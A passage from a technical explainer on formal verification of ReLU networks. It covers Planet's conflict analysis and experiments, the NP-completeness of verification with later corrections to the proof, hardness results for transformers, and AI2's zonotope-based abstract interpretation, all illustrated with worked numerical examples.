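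Planet also gets information from tests that succeed. It picks the solution of the linear program that minimizes the total output of the undecided ReLUs. This pushes each output down towards the lower edge of its triangle, where it equals the true value max(0, c). Planet records the phases of the ReLUs whose outputs reach this edge, and if the SAT solver later picks the same phases, Planet doesn't need to solve a new linear program. In a network without max-pooling, if the smallest total is above 0, at least one undecided ReLU must be active, and Planet adds this as a clause. With max-pooling, Planet must first check that the solution gives the max-pooling neurons correct values.

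### Finding a short reason for a conflict

When a choice of 30 phases fails, a clause that forbids all 30 together is correct but rules out very few combinations. Often only a few of the phases caused the failure. Planet looks for them with elastic filtering, a method Chinneck and Dravnieks published in 1991.

Suppose three ReLUs have the inputs x − 0.5, x − 0.2 and z, and the SAT solver has made the first active, the second inactive and the third active. The first choice means x ≥ 0.5 and the second means x ≤ 0.2, so there is no solution. Planet loosens each constraint by a slack variable that can't be negative:

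x ≥ 0.5 − s₁

x ≤ 0.2 + s₂

z ≥ −s₃

Planet then minimizes the sum of the slacks. One possible solution is s₁ = 0.3 with the other two at 0. Planet makes the constraint with the largest slack strict again by setting s₁ to 0, then solves the program again. Now s₂ has to be 0.3. When Planet sets s₂ to 0 too, no solution remains. The first two phases therefore cannot both hold, whatever the third ReLU does, so the new clause forbids only that pair. A clause about two ReLUs rules out a quarter of all phase combinations, however many ReLUs the network has.

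Elastic filtering requires solving a series of additional linear programs for every conflict. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepCDCL*, reused it in a newer verifier and found that it often took a significant amount of time. They moved it to separate threads so the main search didn't have to wait.

### The vehicle collision study

Ehlers first tested Planet on a network that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. Its six inputs are the two coordinates of the vehicles' relative position, the second vehicle's speed and starting direction, and each vehicle's turning rate. He generated 3,000 examples by simulation, half of them collisions. The network has 40 linear neurons, a layer of max-pooling neurons with four inputs each, 19 ReLUs and two output ReLUs. In 86 of 100 training attempts, the network classified every example correctly.

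The queries concerned local robustness. For each of the first 100 examples, Ehlers looked for the largest perturbation bound ε at which the network is still robust. He repeatedly halved the interval from 0 to 0.05 until he knew this bound to within 0.002, which takes five queries per example, or 500 in total. Each query had a one-hour time limit.

Ehlers compared Planet with Yices and Gurobi. Yices and Gurobi took too long to be practical when given only the network and the property. He then gave them Planet's linear approximation as additional constraints and included the time needed to compute it in the comparison. Yices became much faster but remained slower than Planet, while Gurobi became slightly faster than Planet in most cases.

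### Where the gain came from

Gurobi's result suggests that the linear approximation, rather than the specialized search, accounted for most of the improvement. Gurobi is a general-purpose solver with none of Planet's clause learning or phase inference, yet it could match Planet once it had the same constraints. The search may still have helped, because Planet spent most of its time on linear programs, and Gurobi solves those with much more heavily optimized code than GLPK, which Planet uses. The comparison with Yices is also hard to interpret, since Yices uses exact arithmetic and Planet does not.

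Good bounds help Gurobi because they appear in the 0-or-1 encoding mentioned in the previous section. If δ is 1 for an active ReLU and 0 for an inactive one, the encoding requires

d ≤ uδ

d ≤ c − l(1 − δ)

Solvers of this kind begin by letting δ take any value between 0 and 1. Bunel and colleagues show that d can then be largest when its two limits are equal, at u(c − l)/(u − l), which is the slanted side of Ehlers's triangle. With l = −1, u = 3 and c = 0, δ is 0.25 and both limits are 0.75. With bounds of −100 and 100 and the same c, d can be as large as 50.

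In their earlier paper, Bunel and colleagues tested the effect of the bounds by giving Gurobi the same encoding of the ACAS Xu queries with two sets of bounds, one from simple ranges and one from Planet's linear programs. Gurobi was much slower with the bounds from simple ranges.

Bunel and colleagues also found that Planet could have used its relaxation better. Planet computes its triangles once, before the search. They wrote a verifier that splits ReLUs and uses triangles in the same way, but recomputes all the bounds after every split. Each branch took 1.69 seconds on average, compared with 0.0015 seconds for Planet, yet the new verifier solved considerably more of the ACAS Xu queries because it needed far fewer branches. It also had other advantages, including using Gurobi to solve its linear programs. It was much slower than Planet on the vehicle collision queries.

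Those 500 queries were fairly easy. When Bunel and colleagues reran them on a faster processor, most tools, including Planet and Reluplex, solved all of them in about ten seconds or less. The 188 ACAS Xu queries were harder. Reluplex solved 79% of them within two hours each, more than Planet did. Planet found no counterexample to any of the false properties. It returns one only after every neuron has a phase, whereas Reluplex may find one much earlier.

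Later tools gave better evidence that learned clauses help. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) added a SAT solver with clause learning to Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. It extracts each clause from the proof that a branch has no solution, which avoids the repeated linear programs of elastic filtering. On average, it proved true properties 2.3 to 5 times faster than a version of Marabou that produced the same kind of proof. On false properties, it ranged from somewhat slower to 2.9 times faster.

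Isac and colleagues note that most modern verifiers don't combine the two kinds of reasoning in this way. NeuralSAT, which took part in the 2026 verification competition, is an exception. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes it as combining clause learning with an abstraction of the network. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) also reuses clauses from one query in the next. This would suit a search like the one Ehlers ran for ε, because any combination of phases that is impossible for one ε is also impossible for every smaller one.

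### The digit study

Ehlers's second network was a simplified version of LeNet, a classic image classifier. It correctly labelled 95.05% of the test images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Ehlers gives the network's size as 1,341 neurons with 2¹⁶² combinations of phases, but the layers he lists add up to 1,357 neurons and 2²¹⁰ combinations. His count of 9,344 connections matches the listed layers.

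Most of these neurons pose no difficulty for a verifier because they have no phases. These include 784 input pixels and 507 linear neurons. Only 66 neurons have phases, of which 18 are ReLUs and 48 are max-pooling neurons with 16 inputs each. By comparison, each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs.

Ehlers ran two kinds of query, with a four-hour limit. In the first, Planet searched for any image that the network scores as a 2 by a given margin over every other digit. The second was the robustness query from the first section, which checks whether noise away from the border can make the network classify a 3 as a 4. This time he tried other kinds and amounts of noise.

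| Query | Answer | Time |
|---|---|---|
| An image scored as a 2 by a margin of 20 | found | 4 min 25 s |
| The same, by a margin of 30 | found | 32 min 35 s |
| The same, by a margin of 35 | unknown | over 4 hours |
| The same, by a margin of 50 | none exists | 4 min 41 s |
| A 3 labelled as a 4, each pixel changed by up to 8% | none exists | 1 min 47 s |
| The same, changed by up to 12% | unknown | over 4 hours |
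| The same, with smooth noise of any strength | none exists | 9 min 2 s |

The first four rows show how much the difficulty depends on the question. A margin of 20 is easy to reach and a margin of 50 is clearly out of reach, so Planet settled both in under five minutes. For a margin of 35, which is close to the largest the network can produce, neither Planet nor Gurobi with Planet's approximation found an answer in four hours.

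Planet's solving time also rose sharply with the amount of noise. It proved the mistake impossible for changes of up to 8% in less than two minutes, but timed out at 12%. Its output showed that it was learning long clauses, each of which rules out few combinations.

For the last query, Ehlers wanted noise that resembles stains on scanned paper. He put no limit on how much a pixel could change, but required the changes to neighbouring pixels to differ by at most 5% of the intensity range. The border pixels stay fixed, so the change can grow to about half the range in the middle of the image. Planet still proved that the network never labels the result as a 4. The noise constraints are linear, so Planet can add them directly to its linear program. Ehlers concluded that a realistic noise model can make verification faster, though his evidence covers only one image and one wrong label.

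Ehlers called the method "quite fragile and prone to timeouts" for difficult properties. Planet solves two linear programs per neuron before the search begins. On the original LeNet, a single one took more than 30 minutes, so Ehlers simplified the network.

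## Why is verifying a ReLU network NP-complete?

In the worst case, Reluplex and Planet must check every combination of phases. A complete method that is fast on every network almost certainly doesn't exist, because the problem is NP-complete. Katz and colleagues announced this result in the preprint that introduced Reluplex. Their proof had two errors, which later work repaired, but the result is correct.

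### The decision problem

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no questions, and the question here is whether a given ReLU network has a counterexample. A counterexample is an input and its output that together satisfy the linear constraints describing a violation. All weights, biases and constants are fractions, so a computer can store them exactly.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes is at most some fixed power of the length of its input. P is the class of questions that such algorithms can answer. NP is the class of questions for which every "yes" answer has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time.

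A well-known problem in NP is 3-SAT. It concerns formulas such as

(x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or x₂ or not x₃) and (not x₂ or x₃ or x₄)

Each bracket is a clause, and each of its three entries is a literal, meaning a variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Here, setting x₂ and x₄ to true and the other two to false works. This choice is the certificate, and it is quick to check. Finding one can take much longer, since n variables allow 2ⁿ choices and all known algorithms take exponential time on some formulas.

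A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time translation can turn any question in NP into an instance of it with the same answer. Such a translation is called a reduction. Computer scientists showed in the early 1970s that 3-SAT is NP-hard, so a reduction from 3-SAT to another problem proves that the other problem is NP-hard too. A problem is NP-complete if it is NP-hard and also belongs to NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would mean that P equals NP. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

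### Building a formula out of neurons

Katz and colleagues translated 3-SAT formulas into networks. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Small pieces of network, called gadgets, then do the work of "not", "or" and "and":

NOT(x) = 1 − x

OR(a, b, c) = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

AND(c₁, …, cₘ) = c₁ + … + cₘ

The OR gadget returns 1 if at least one of its three literals is 1, and 0 otherwise. Its ReLU stops a clause with several true literals from counting more than once. Without it, a clause with three true literals could make up for two clauses with no true literals. The AND gadget counts the true clauses, so a formula with m clauses is true exactly when the output y equals m.

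The table shows the example formula for three choices of inputs. Each clause column gives the sum of the clause's literals, followed by the output of its OR gadget.

| x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Clause 3 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1 → 1 | 3 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 2 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 2 → 1 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 → 0 | 2 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 2 |

The first choice is the only one that satisfies the formula and the only one for which y reaches 3. If the inputs are always 0 or 1, a verifier that could quickly decide whether y can equal 3 could therefore quickly decide whether the formula has a solution.

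### Forcing the inputs to be 0 or 1

Network inputs are real numbers, and linear constraints can't restrict an input to just 0 and 1. If both 0 and 1 satisfy a linear inequality, so does every number between them. Katz and colleagues therefore added one more gadget for each input, with a very small number ε:

z = ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε)

They limited x to the range from 0 to 1 and required z to lie between 0 and ε, which was supposed to ensure that x is within ε of 0 or 1. But z never exceeds ε in that range, so every x between 0 and 1 passes. If ε is 0.1, for example, z is 0.1 at x = 0, falls to 0 at x = 0.1, stays at 0 until x = 0.9, and rises to 0.1 again at x = 1. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, pointed out this error.

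If every input is 1/2, every literal is also 1/2, negated or not, because 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. The three literals in each clause then sum to 1.5, so every OR gadget returns 1 − ReLU(−0.5) = 1. All clauses therefore count as true, and every formula appears satisfiable.

Consider the formula whose eight clauses contain x₁, x₂ and x₃ in every combination of negated and not negated. Any assignment of true and false makes exactly one clause false, so the formula has no solution. If each input is 0 or 1, y is always 7, but y is 8 when all three inputs are 1/2.

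Sälzer and Lange replaced the faulty gadget with

z = ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2 = |x − 1/2| − 1/2

and required z to be exactly 0. The distance between x and 1/2 must then be exactly 1/2, which leaves only 0 and 1. The input 1/2 gives z = −1/2 and fails. This is close to the original gadget. If ε is 1/2, the two ReLUs are the same, and the repair consists of requiring their sum to equal its largest value, ε, rather than to lie anywhere between 0 and ε.

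With this change the reduction works. A formula with n variables and m clauses needs 2n + m ReLUs, or 11 for the example, so the translation is fast. Katz and colleagues separately published a slightly different repair of the gadget in a 2021 extended version of their paper. The error affected only the proof, since Reluplex does not use these gadgets.

### Why phases serve as the certificate

NP-completeness also requires that the problem belongs to NP, so every "yes" answer needs a certificate. Katz and colleagues used the counterexample as the certificate. A computer checks it by running the network on that input and testing the constraints.

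Sälzer and Lange found a gap in this argument too. The check is fast only if the counterexample has a short description, but a real number can have infinitely many digits, and even a fraction can have an enormous numerator and denominator. Katz and colleagues gave no reason, even in their extended version, why a network with a counterexample must have one with a short description.

Sälzer and Lange used the phases of the ReLUs as the certificate instead. One bit per ReLU is enough, so the certificate for an ACAS Xu network is 300 bits long. With the phases fixed, the checker only has to solve one linear program, which takes polynomial time, and any solution contains a counterexample. Conversely, any counterexample puts each ReLU into some phase, and those phases pass the check. The certificate doesn't include the input, so the length of the input doesn't matter.

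*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) showed that the same argument also fills the gap in the original proof. If a linear program with fractions as coefficients has a solution, it has one whose description is at most polynomially longer than the program. Such a solution can be found by turning some of the inequalities into equations and solving them, which keeps the numerators and denominators reasonably short. So a network with a counterexample always has a short one, and the input can serve as a certificate after all. The argument works for any activation function made of finitely many straight pieces.

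The phase certificate is a special case of a 1985 result by Sontag, who determined how hard it is to decide statements that use only addition, comparison and logical connectives. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026), a short formula of this kind can describe everything a ReLU network computes.

These certificates, each a single input, exist only for "yes" answers, where the property is false. A problem is in coNP if its opposite question is in NP, so deciding whether a property is true is coNP-complete. If every true property had a short proof checkable in polynomial time, NP would equal coNP, which most theorists doubt. A verifier may need an exponentially long proof to show that a property is true.

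### Hardness in very simple networks

The networks in the reduction have several layers and several outputs. Sälzer and Lange showed that one hidden layer and one output are enough for NP-hardness. They combined the gadgets into a single sum:

y = |x₁ − 1/2| + … + |xₙ − 1/2| − ReLU(1 − s₁) − … − ReLU(1 − sₘ)

Here sⱼ is the sum of the literals in clause j, and each absolute value takes two ReLUs. The inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the question is whether y can equal n/2. The absolute values add up to n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1. Each remaining term lowers y unless its clause is true, so y reaches n/2 only if the inputs satisfy the formula.

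For the example formula, n/2 is 2. The inputs 0, 1, 0, 1 give y = 2. The inputs 1, 0, 1, 0 give 2 − 1 = 1, because the second clause is false. Four inputs of 1/2 give 0.

The problem remains NP-hard even if every weight and bias is 0, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number, whatever those two numbers are. So the hardness doesn't come from unusual weights either.

Limiting verification to a small neighbourhood does not make it easier in general, because a network can fit all its bends into a region of any size. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that verification is coNP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, on any input set that contains an open set, such as the inside of a tiny ball.

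Limiting the number of ReLUs does make verification easier. If a network has at most 20, a verifier has to solve at most 2²⁰ linear programs, or about a million. This limit doesn't depend on the number of inputs or purely linear neurons, so the total time is polynomial. The same is true if a network has many ReLUs but at most 20 are unstable. Sälzer and Lange concluded that the problem is hard because of the number of ReLUs.

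### Few inputs

The ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, which also limits the number of phase combinations that can occur. With two inputs, each ReLU in the first hidden layer changes phase along a straight line. Fifty lines divide a plane into at most 1,276 regions, so at most 1,276 of the roughly 10¹⁵ phase combinations of 50 ReLUs can occur. With five inputs, the limit is about 2.4 million.

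A verifier can therefore list the regions and solve one linear program for each. This takes polynomial time for a fixed number of inputs and layers, but the exponent soon becomes too large as those numbers grow. In a network with five inputs and six layers of 50 ReLUs, the size of an ACAS Xu network, each layer can divide every existing region into as many as 2.4 million pieces, so there could be up to about 2 × 10³⁸ regions. That is far fewer than the 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of phases, but still too many to list.

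Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, asked whether a cleverer algorithm could do much better. For d inputs, n neurons in each hidden layer and ℓ layers including the output, listing the regions takes time roughly proportional to

n^((ℓ−1)d)

Ideally, an algorithm's running time would have an exponent that does not grow with d. The running time could still include a factor that grows rapidly with d, but for any fixed d the algorithm would scale well to larger networks. Froese and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, no such algorithm exists, even for one hidden layer. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, meaning that 3-SAT takes exponential time, then listing the regions is essentially the best possible method in the worst case.

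The problem stays NP-hard even when the number of input variables is small and fixed, if the number of layers can grow. A deep network can fold its input space repeatedly, so even with a single input variable, the number of linear pieces can double with each layer.

### Approximate answers

A user may be satisfied with an approximate answer. For robustness, the exact answer is the size r₀ of the smallest change to an input that alters its label. A faster method might instead find a smaller number r and guarantee that no change below r alters the label. The ratio r₀/r measures how far r falls short of the exact answer.

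Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, proved that even approximating the smallest input change that alters a network's classification is hard when the change is measured by the sum of the absolute changes to all the inputs. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor smaller than about ln n of the true minimum for every network with n neurons. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9. They proved this by reduction from Set Cover, the problem of choosing the fewest sets from a collection that together contain every element. Froese and colleagues later proved that approximating a network's largest output to within any constant factor is also NP-hard.

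The networks Weng and colleagues tested were much easier than this. On small ones, their fast methods found values of r within a factor of two or three of the exact r₀ from Reluplex, and ran more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex. A good approximation is therefore often possible, but no fast method can guarantee one for every network.

### Harder questions about the same networks

Some questions about a network are harder than finding a single bad input, such as whether it has a backdoor, a hidden trigger pattern that makes it misclassify every input to which an attacker adds it. Answering this requires determining whether there is a single trigger that works for all inputs. Wurm proved that if the trigger's values come from a fixed finite set, this problem is complete for a class one level above NP. A polynomial number of ordinary robustness checks therefore can't settle it unless a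 widely held assumption similar to P ≠ NP is false.

Verification also becomes harder if the weights are uncertain, for example because of memory faults. An ordinary query multiplies unknown values by known weights, so its constraints are linear once each ReLU's phase is fixed. With uncertain weights, it multiplies unknowns by each other, which gives polynomial equations. Wurm showed that this problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, even for a network with no ReLUs.

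The NP-completeness theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas computers round. Wurm cites a result by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer that verifying networks that compute with a fixed number of bits is PSPACE-complete if the specification can refer to individual bits. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and it is probably much larger than NP.

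### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, take texts of varying length as input. Their attention layers combine information from different positions in the text. The basic verification question is whether any text at all leads to a given output.

No algorithm can always answer this question if the text can be arbitrarily long. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) proved this for transformers with elaborate information about word positions. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) then proved it for a much simpler kind, with two attention layers and no position information. Such a transformer can test whether the counts of different words in a text solve a polynomial equation. Deciding whether such equations have whole-number solutions is Hilbert's tenth problem, which has been known to be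 undecidable since 1970.

Limiting the precision of the numbers makes the question decidable, but still extremely hard. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, studied a simplified form of attention in which each position attends to exactly one other. The problem is then EXPSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory. It is this hard because even a small transformer can count to a doubly exponential number such as 2^(2ᴺ), so the shortest text that triggers an output may be that long. EXPSPACE-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithms, whether or not P = NP.

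Language models in use have a maximum text length, which makes verifying them much more like verifying ReLU networks. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) considers transformers with two attention layers, limited precision and an explicit length limit. Proving that such a transformer never produces a particular output is coNP-complete, as is proving a property of a ReLU network.

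### What the theorem means for trained networks

Because verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, every sound and complete verifier takes more than polynomial time on some networks if P ≠ NP. The theorem does not identify those networks or give a running time for any particular network, so no one could have used it to predict even roughly how long Reluplex would take on ACAS Xu.

The networks in these proofs are also constructed to encode logical formulas rather than trained on data. Trained networks may have structure that makes them easier to verify. SAT solvers also face an NP-complete problem, yet they often solve large practical instances quickly. Katz and colleagues similarly expected Reluplex to perform poorly in the worst case but reasonably well in practice.

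Perhaps hard networks depend on exact coincidences between weights, which training would rarely produce. The simplex method has hard cases of this kind. It takes exponential time on some carefully constructed linear programs, but adding a little random noise to the numbers in any linear program makes the expected time polynomial. This kind of study, called smoothed analysis, helps explain why the simplex method is fast in practice.

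In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) considered ReLU networks with one hidden layer and weights between −1 and 1, and added random noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) to every weight and bias. The paper proves that no sound and complete verifier has a polynomial expected running time on all such noisy networks, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time.

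The proof uses formulas that either have a solution or leave at least a tenth of their clauses false however the variables are set. Telling these two kinds apart is still NP-hard. For a formula with 600 clauses, the network's largest output is 200 if the formula has a solution and at most 180 if it doesn't. The verifier has to decide whether the output can exceed 190, so the noise would have to shift the largest output by at least 10 to change the answer. On average, the noise can shift it by at most about 5. Both shifts grow in proportion to the number of clauses, so the noise almost never changes the answer for a large formula.

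This shows that the hardness does not come only from coincidences that small changes would break. But the noisy networks still encode formulas, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify. Experiments are needed to find out how hard those are.

The theorem implies that, unless P = NP, no verifier can be both sound and complete for all ReLU networks and always finish in polynomial time. AI2 is sound but incomplete.

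## How does AI2 prove properties without checking every case?

AI2 encloses all the inputs in one shape, calculates for each layer a new shape that contains everything the layer can produce, and checks whether the last shape contains a forbidden output. This takes a single pass through the network, without searching through phases. The shapes may also contain values that the network never produces, and these can prevent a proof.

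AI2 uses abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 to analyse ordinary programs. Gehr, Mirman and colleagues applied it to neural networks in 2018 in *AI2*, which stands for Abstract Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence.

### Boxes, zonotopes and polyhedra

AI2's user first chooses a kind of shape, called an abstract domain. Gehr and colleagues compare three domains on four inputs: (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2).

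A box limits each coordinate separately. The smallest box around the four points has x₁ between 0 and 2 and x₂ between 1 and 3.

A zonotope can also link the coordinates. It consists of a centre plus a weighted sum of noise terms, each of which ranges over an interval. The paper's zonotope for the four points has its centre at (1, 2) and three noise terms between −1 and 1:

x₁ = 1 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂

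x₂ = 2 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₃

Both coordinates contain ε₁. To reach the box's corner at (0, 3), ε₁ would have to be −1 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, so the zonotope excludes that corner. It excludes (2, 1) for the same reason. Zhang and Wiklicky (2026) reuse this example in *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* and list the seven whole-number points that remain.

A polyhedron can have any flat sides, so it can fit the points more closely. The paper's polyhedron is the smallest convex region that contains all four:

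x₂ ≤ 2x₁ + 1

x₂ ≤ 4 − x₁

x₂ ≥ 1

x₂ ≥ x₁

The table compares the three shapes. Its last row gives the range of 2x₁ − x₂, a weighted sum that a neuron might compute. At the four points, this sum is −1, 1, −1 and 2.

| | Box | Zonotope | Polyhedron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-number points inside | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Area | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Range of 2x₁ − x₂ | −3 to 3 | −2 to 2 | −1 to 2 |

Suppose the property is that 2x₁ − x₂ is at least −2. The zonotope and the polyhedron prove it, but the box does not, because it contains the point (0, 3), where the value is −3.

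The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a simpler case. A network takes an input x between 0 and 1 and adds x and −x, so its output is always 0. Using boxes, −x is bounded between −1 and 0, so the computed bounds on the output are −1 and 1. Using a zonotope, x is represented as 0.5 + 0.5ε and −x as −0.5 − 0.5ε, so the sum is exactly 0.

More precise shapes take longer to process. To find the largest value of a coordinate in a zonotope, AI2 just adds the absolute values of that coordinate's noise weights to its value at the centre. For a polyhedron, it must solve a linear program. Analysis with polyhedra took several days even on the smallest networks Gehr and colleagues tried, which had as few as 60 neurons in their layers.

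### One layer, step by step

Gehr and colleagues push their zonotope through a layer with two neurons:

y₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

y₂ = ReLU(x₂)

They want to prove that y₂ is at least y₁ for all four inputs.

AI2 begins with the weighted sums. Call them a₁ and a₂. Substituting the formulas for x₁ and x₂ gives

a₁ = 2(1 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂) − (2 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₃) = 0.5ε₁ + ε₂ − 0.5ε₃

a₂ = 2 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₃

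This step is exact. The result is again a zonotope, and it contains only points that come from the original one.

AI2 then applies the ReLUs one at a time. Since a₁ lies between −2 and 2, the first ReLU is unstable, so AI2 splits the zonotope along the line a₁ = 0. The two pieces lack the symmetry of a zonotope, so AI2 covers each with a slightly larger zonotope. It does this by narrowing the range of ε₂ to between 0 and 1 for the active piece and between −1 and 0 for the inactive piece.

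Narrowing the range of ε₂ loses no point that belongs in the active piece, because several combinations of noise terms can give the same point. For example, the point (0.5, 2) comes from ε₁ = 1, ε₂ = −0.5 and ε₃ = −1, but also from ε₁ = 0, ε₂ = 0.5 and ε₃ = 0. The zonotope for the active piece also contains some points that don't belong there, with a₁ as low as −1.

AI2 then applies the ReLU to each piece. The active piece stays as it is. In the inactive piece the first coordinate becomes 0, which flattens the piece into a line segment from (0, 1) to (0, 3).

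Finally, AI2 joins the pieces by finding one zonotope that contains both. In this example the active piece already contains the whole segment, so the join is the active piece. The second ReLU changes nothing, because a₂ is always between 1 and 3.

| Stage | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Range of ε₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂ | 2 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₃ | −1 to 1 |
| Weighted sums | 0.5ε₁ + ε₂ − 0.5ε₃ | 2 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₃ | −1 to 1 |
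| Active piece after the ReLU | 0.5ε₁ + ε₂ − 0.5ε₃ | 2 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₃ | 0 to 1 |
| Inactive piece after the ReLU | 0 | 2 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₃ | no longer appears |
| Output | 0.5ε₁ + ε₂ − 0.5ε₃ | 2 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₃ | 0 to 1 |

To check the property, AI2 subtracts one output from the other:

y₂ − y₁ = 2 − ε₂ + ε₃

The smallest possible value of y₂ − y₁ is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, so y₂ is always at least y₁. This bound is exact, because the input (2, 2) makes both outputs equal to 2. Boxes can't prove this property because they allow y₁ to be as large as 3 and y₂ as small as 1.

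The same zonotope cannot prove that y₁ is at least 0, although this is true of every ReLU output. If ε₁ is −1, ε₂ is 0 and ε₃ is 1, the formula gives y₁ = −1. A box can prove this property because it cuts off the range of y₁ at 0. So zonotopes usually fit more closely than boxes, but they are not better for every property. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) notes that there is generally no single best way to approximate an operation.

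### From one layer to a whole network

AI2 handles convolutional and max-pooling layers with the same operations. In a convolutional layer, each neuron takes its inputs from a small patch of the image, and neurons for different patches share the same weights. AI2 writes the layer as one matrix with many zeros. For a 4 × 4 image and a 2 × 2 patch, the matrix has 9 rows, one for each position of the patch, and 16 columns. Each row contains the same four weights in different columns.

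For a max-pooling neuron, AI2 splits the shape into one case for each input that could be the largest, uses that input as the neuron's output in that case, and joins the results.

An abstract domain only has to apply weighted sums, intersect a shape with linear constraints, join two shapes, and represent an empty set. Each result may be larger than the true set but must contain all of it.

Gehr and colleagues prove that if every operation in a network meets this condition, then for any input shape, the output shape contains the network's output for every point in the input shape. They prove this layer by layer, showing that if a shape contains all the values that can enter a layer, the next shape contains all the values that can leave it.

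To prove a property, AI2 intersects the final shape with the constraints that describe a violation. If the intersection is empty, no input in the set can violate the property.

### Why a failed proof is not a counterexample

If the intersection is not empty, the final shape contains at least one forbidden output, but the network may never produce it. In the example above, the final zonotope contains the point (−1, 2), which violates the property y₁ ≥ 0, but no input leads to this point. Singh and colleagues explain that a failed proof can mean either that the property is false or that the approximation was too coarse. AI2 cannot distinguish these cases, and it never returns a counterexample.

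This matters when many of the properties are false. *Optimization and Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues, 2019) presents Charon, a tool that combines an analysis like AI2's with a search for misclassified inputs. Charon disproved 123 of 585 robustness properties of fully connected image classifiers. AI2 could only have returned an inconclusive result or run out of time on those 123, however precise its shapes.

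Extra constraints can remove some of the false points. For every unstable ReLU, a constrained zonotope also requires the output to be at least 0 and at least as large as the input. This would be enough to prove the property left unproved in the example, but finding bounds then requires solving linear programs. Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, tried both ordinary and constrained zonotopes on the ACAS Xu networks, to bound the error caused by rounding a network's numbers to a few bits. Ordinary zonotopes were nearly 300 times faster on average than an existing method. Constrained zonotopes gave error ranges 70 to 85% narrower than that method for the two smallest input regions, but wider ones for larger regions.

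Some of the imprecision is unavoidable, whatever network is used. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that some datasets of only three points on a line have no ReLU classifier that boxes can fully verify. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) shows that even Planet's triangle relaxation cannot exactly analyze any ReLU network that computes certain simple functions of several inputs.

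### Keeping several zonotopes

AI2 loses much of its precision when it joins two pieces. It can avoid this by keeping the pieces separate and passing each one through the rest of the network.

A small network from Anderson and colleagues shows the benefit. It has two inputs between 0 and 1 and two ReLUs, whose weighted sums are

p = x₁ − 3x₂ + 1

q = 3x₂ + 1

The ReLU for q is always active, because q is at least 1. The network has two labels, A and B, and the score of B exceeds that of A by

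4.2 − 2 ReLU(p) − 0.1q

The property is that this lead is always positive. If the ReLU for p is inactive, the lead is 4.2 − 0.1q, which is at least 3.8 because q is at most 4. If it is active, the lead is 2.1 − 2x₁ + 5.7x₂, which is at least 0.1. AI2 can prove both cases with two separate zonotopes. If it joins them into one, that zonotope includes an output where both labels score 1.2, so the proof fails.

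Each unstable ReLU can double the number of zonotopes, so keeping every piece would bring back the exponential growth that AI2 is meant to avoid. AI2 therefore lets the user set a limit N. When there are more than N zonotopes, it repeatedly joins two whose bounding boxes have nearby centres. The running time grows only polynomially with N, so the user can raise N gradually to get more precision.

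Splitting the input region also improves precision. If Charon can neither prove a property nor find a counterexample, it cuts the region in two and analyses each half, which gives smaller shapes throughout the network. Rules learned from earlier verification problems determine where it cuts and whether it uses boxes or zonotopes.

### Brightened images

Gehr and colleagues tested AI2 on classifiers for the MNIST digits and for CIFAR-10, which contains 32 × 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes. They took ten images from each dataset and considered what happens when bright pixels become brighter.

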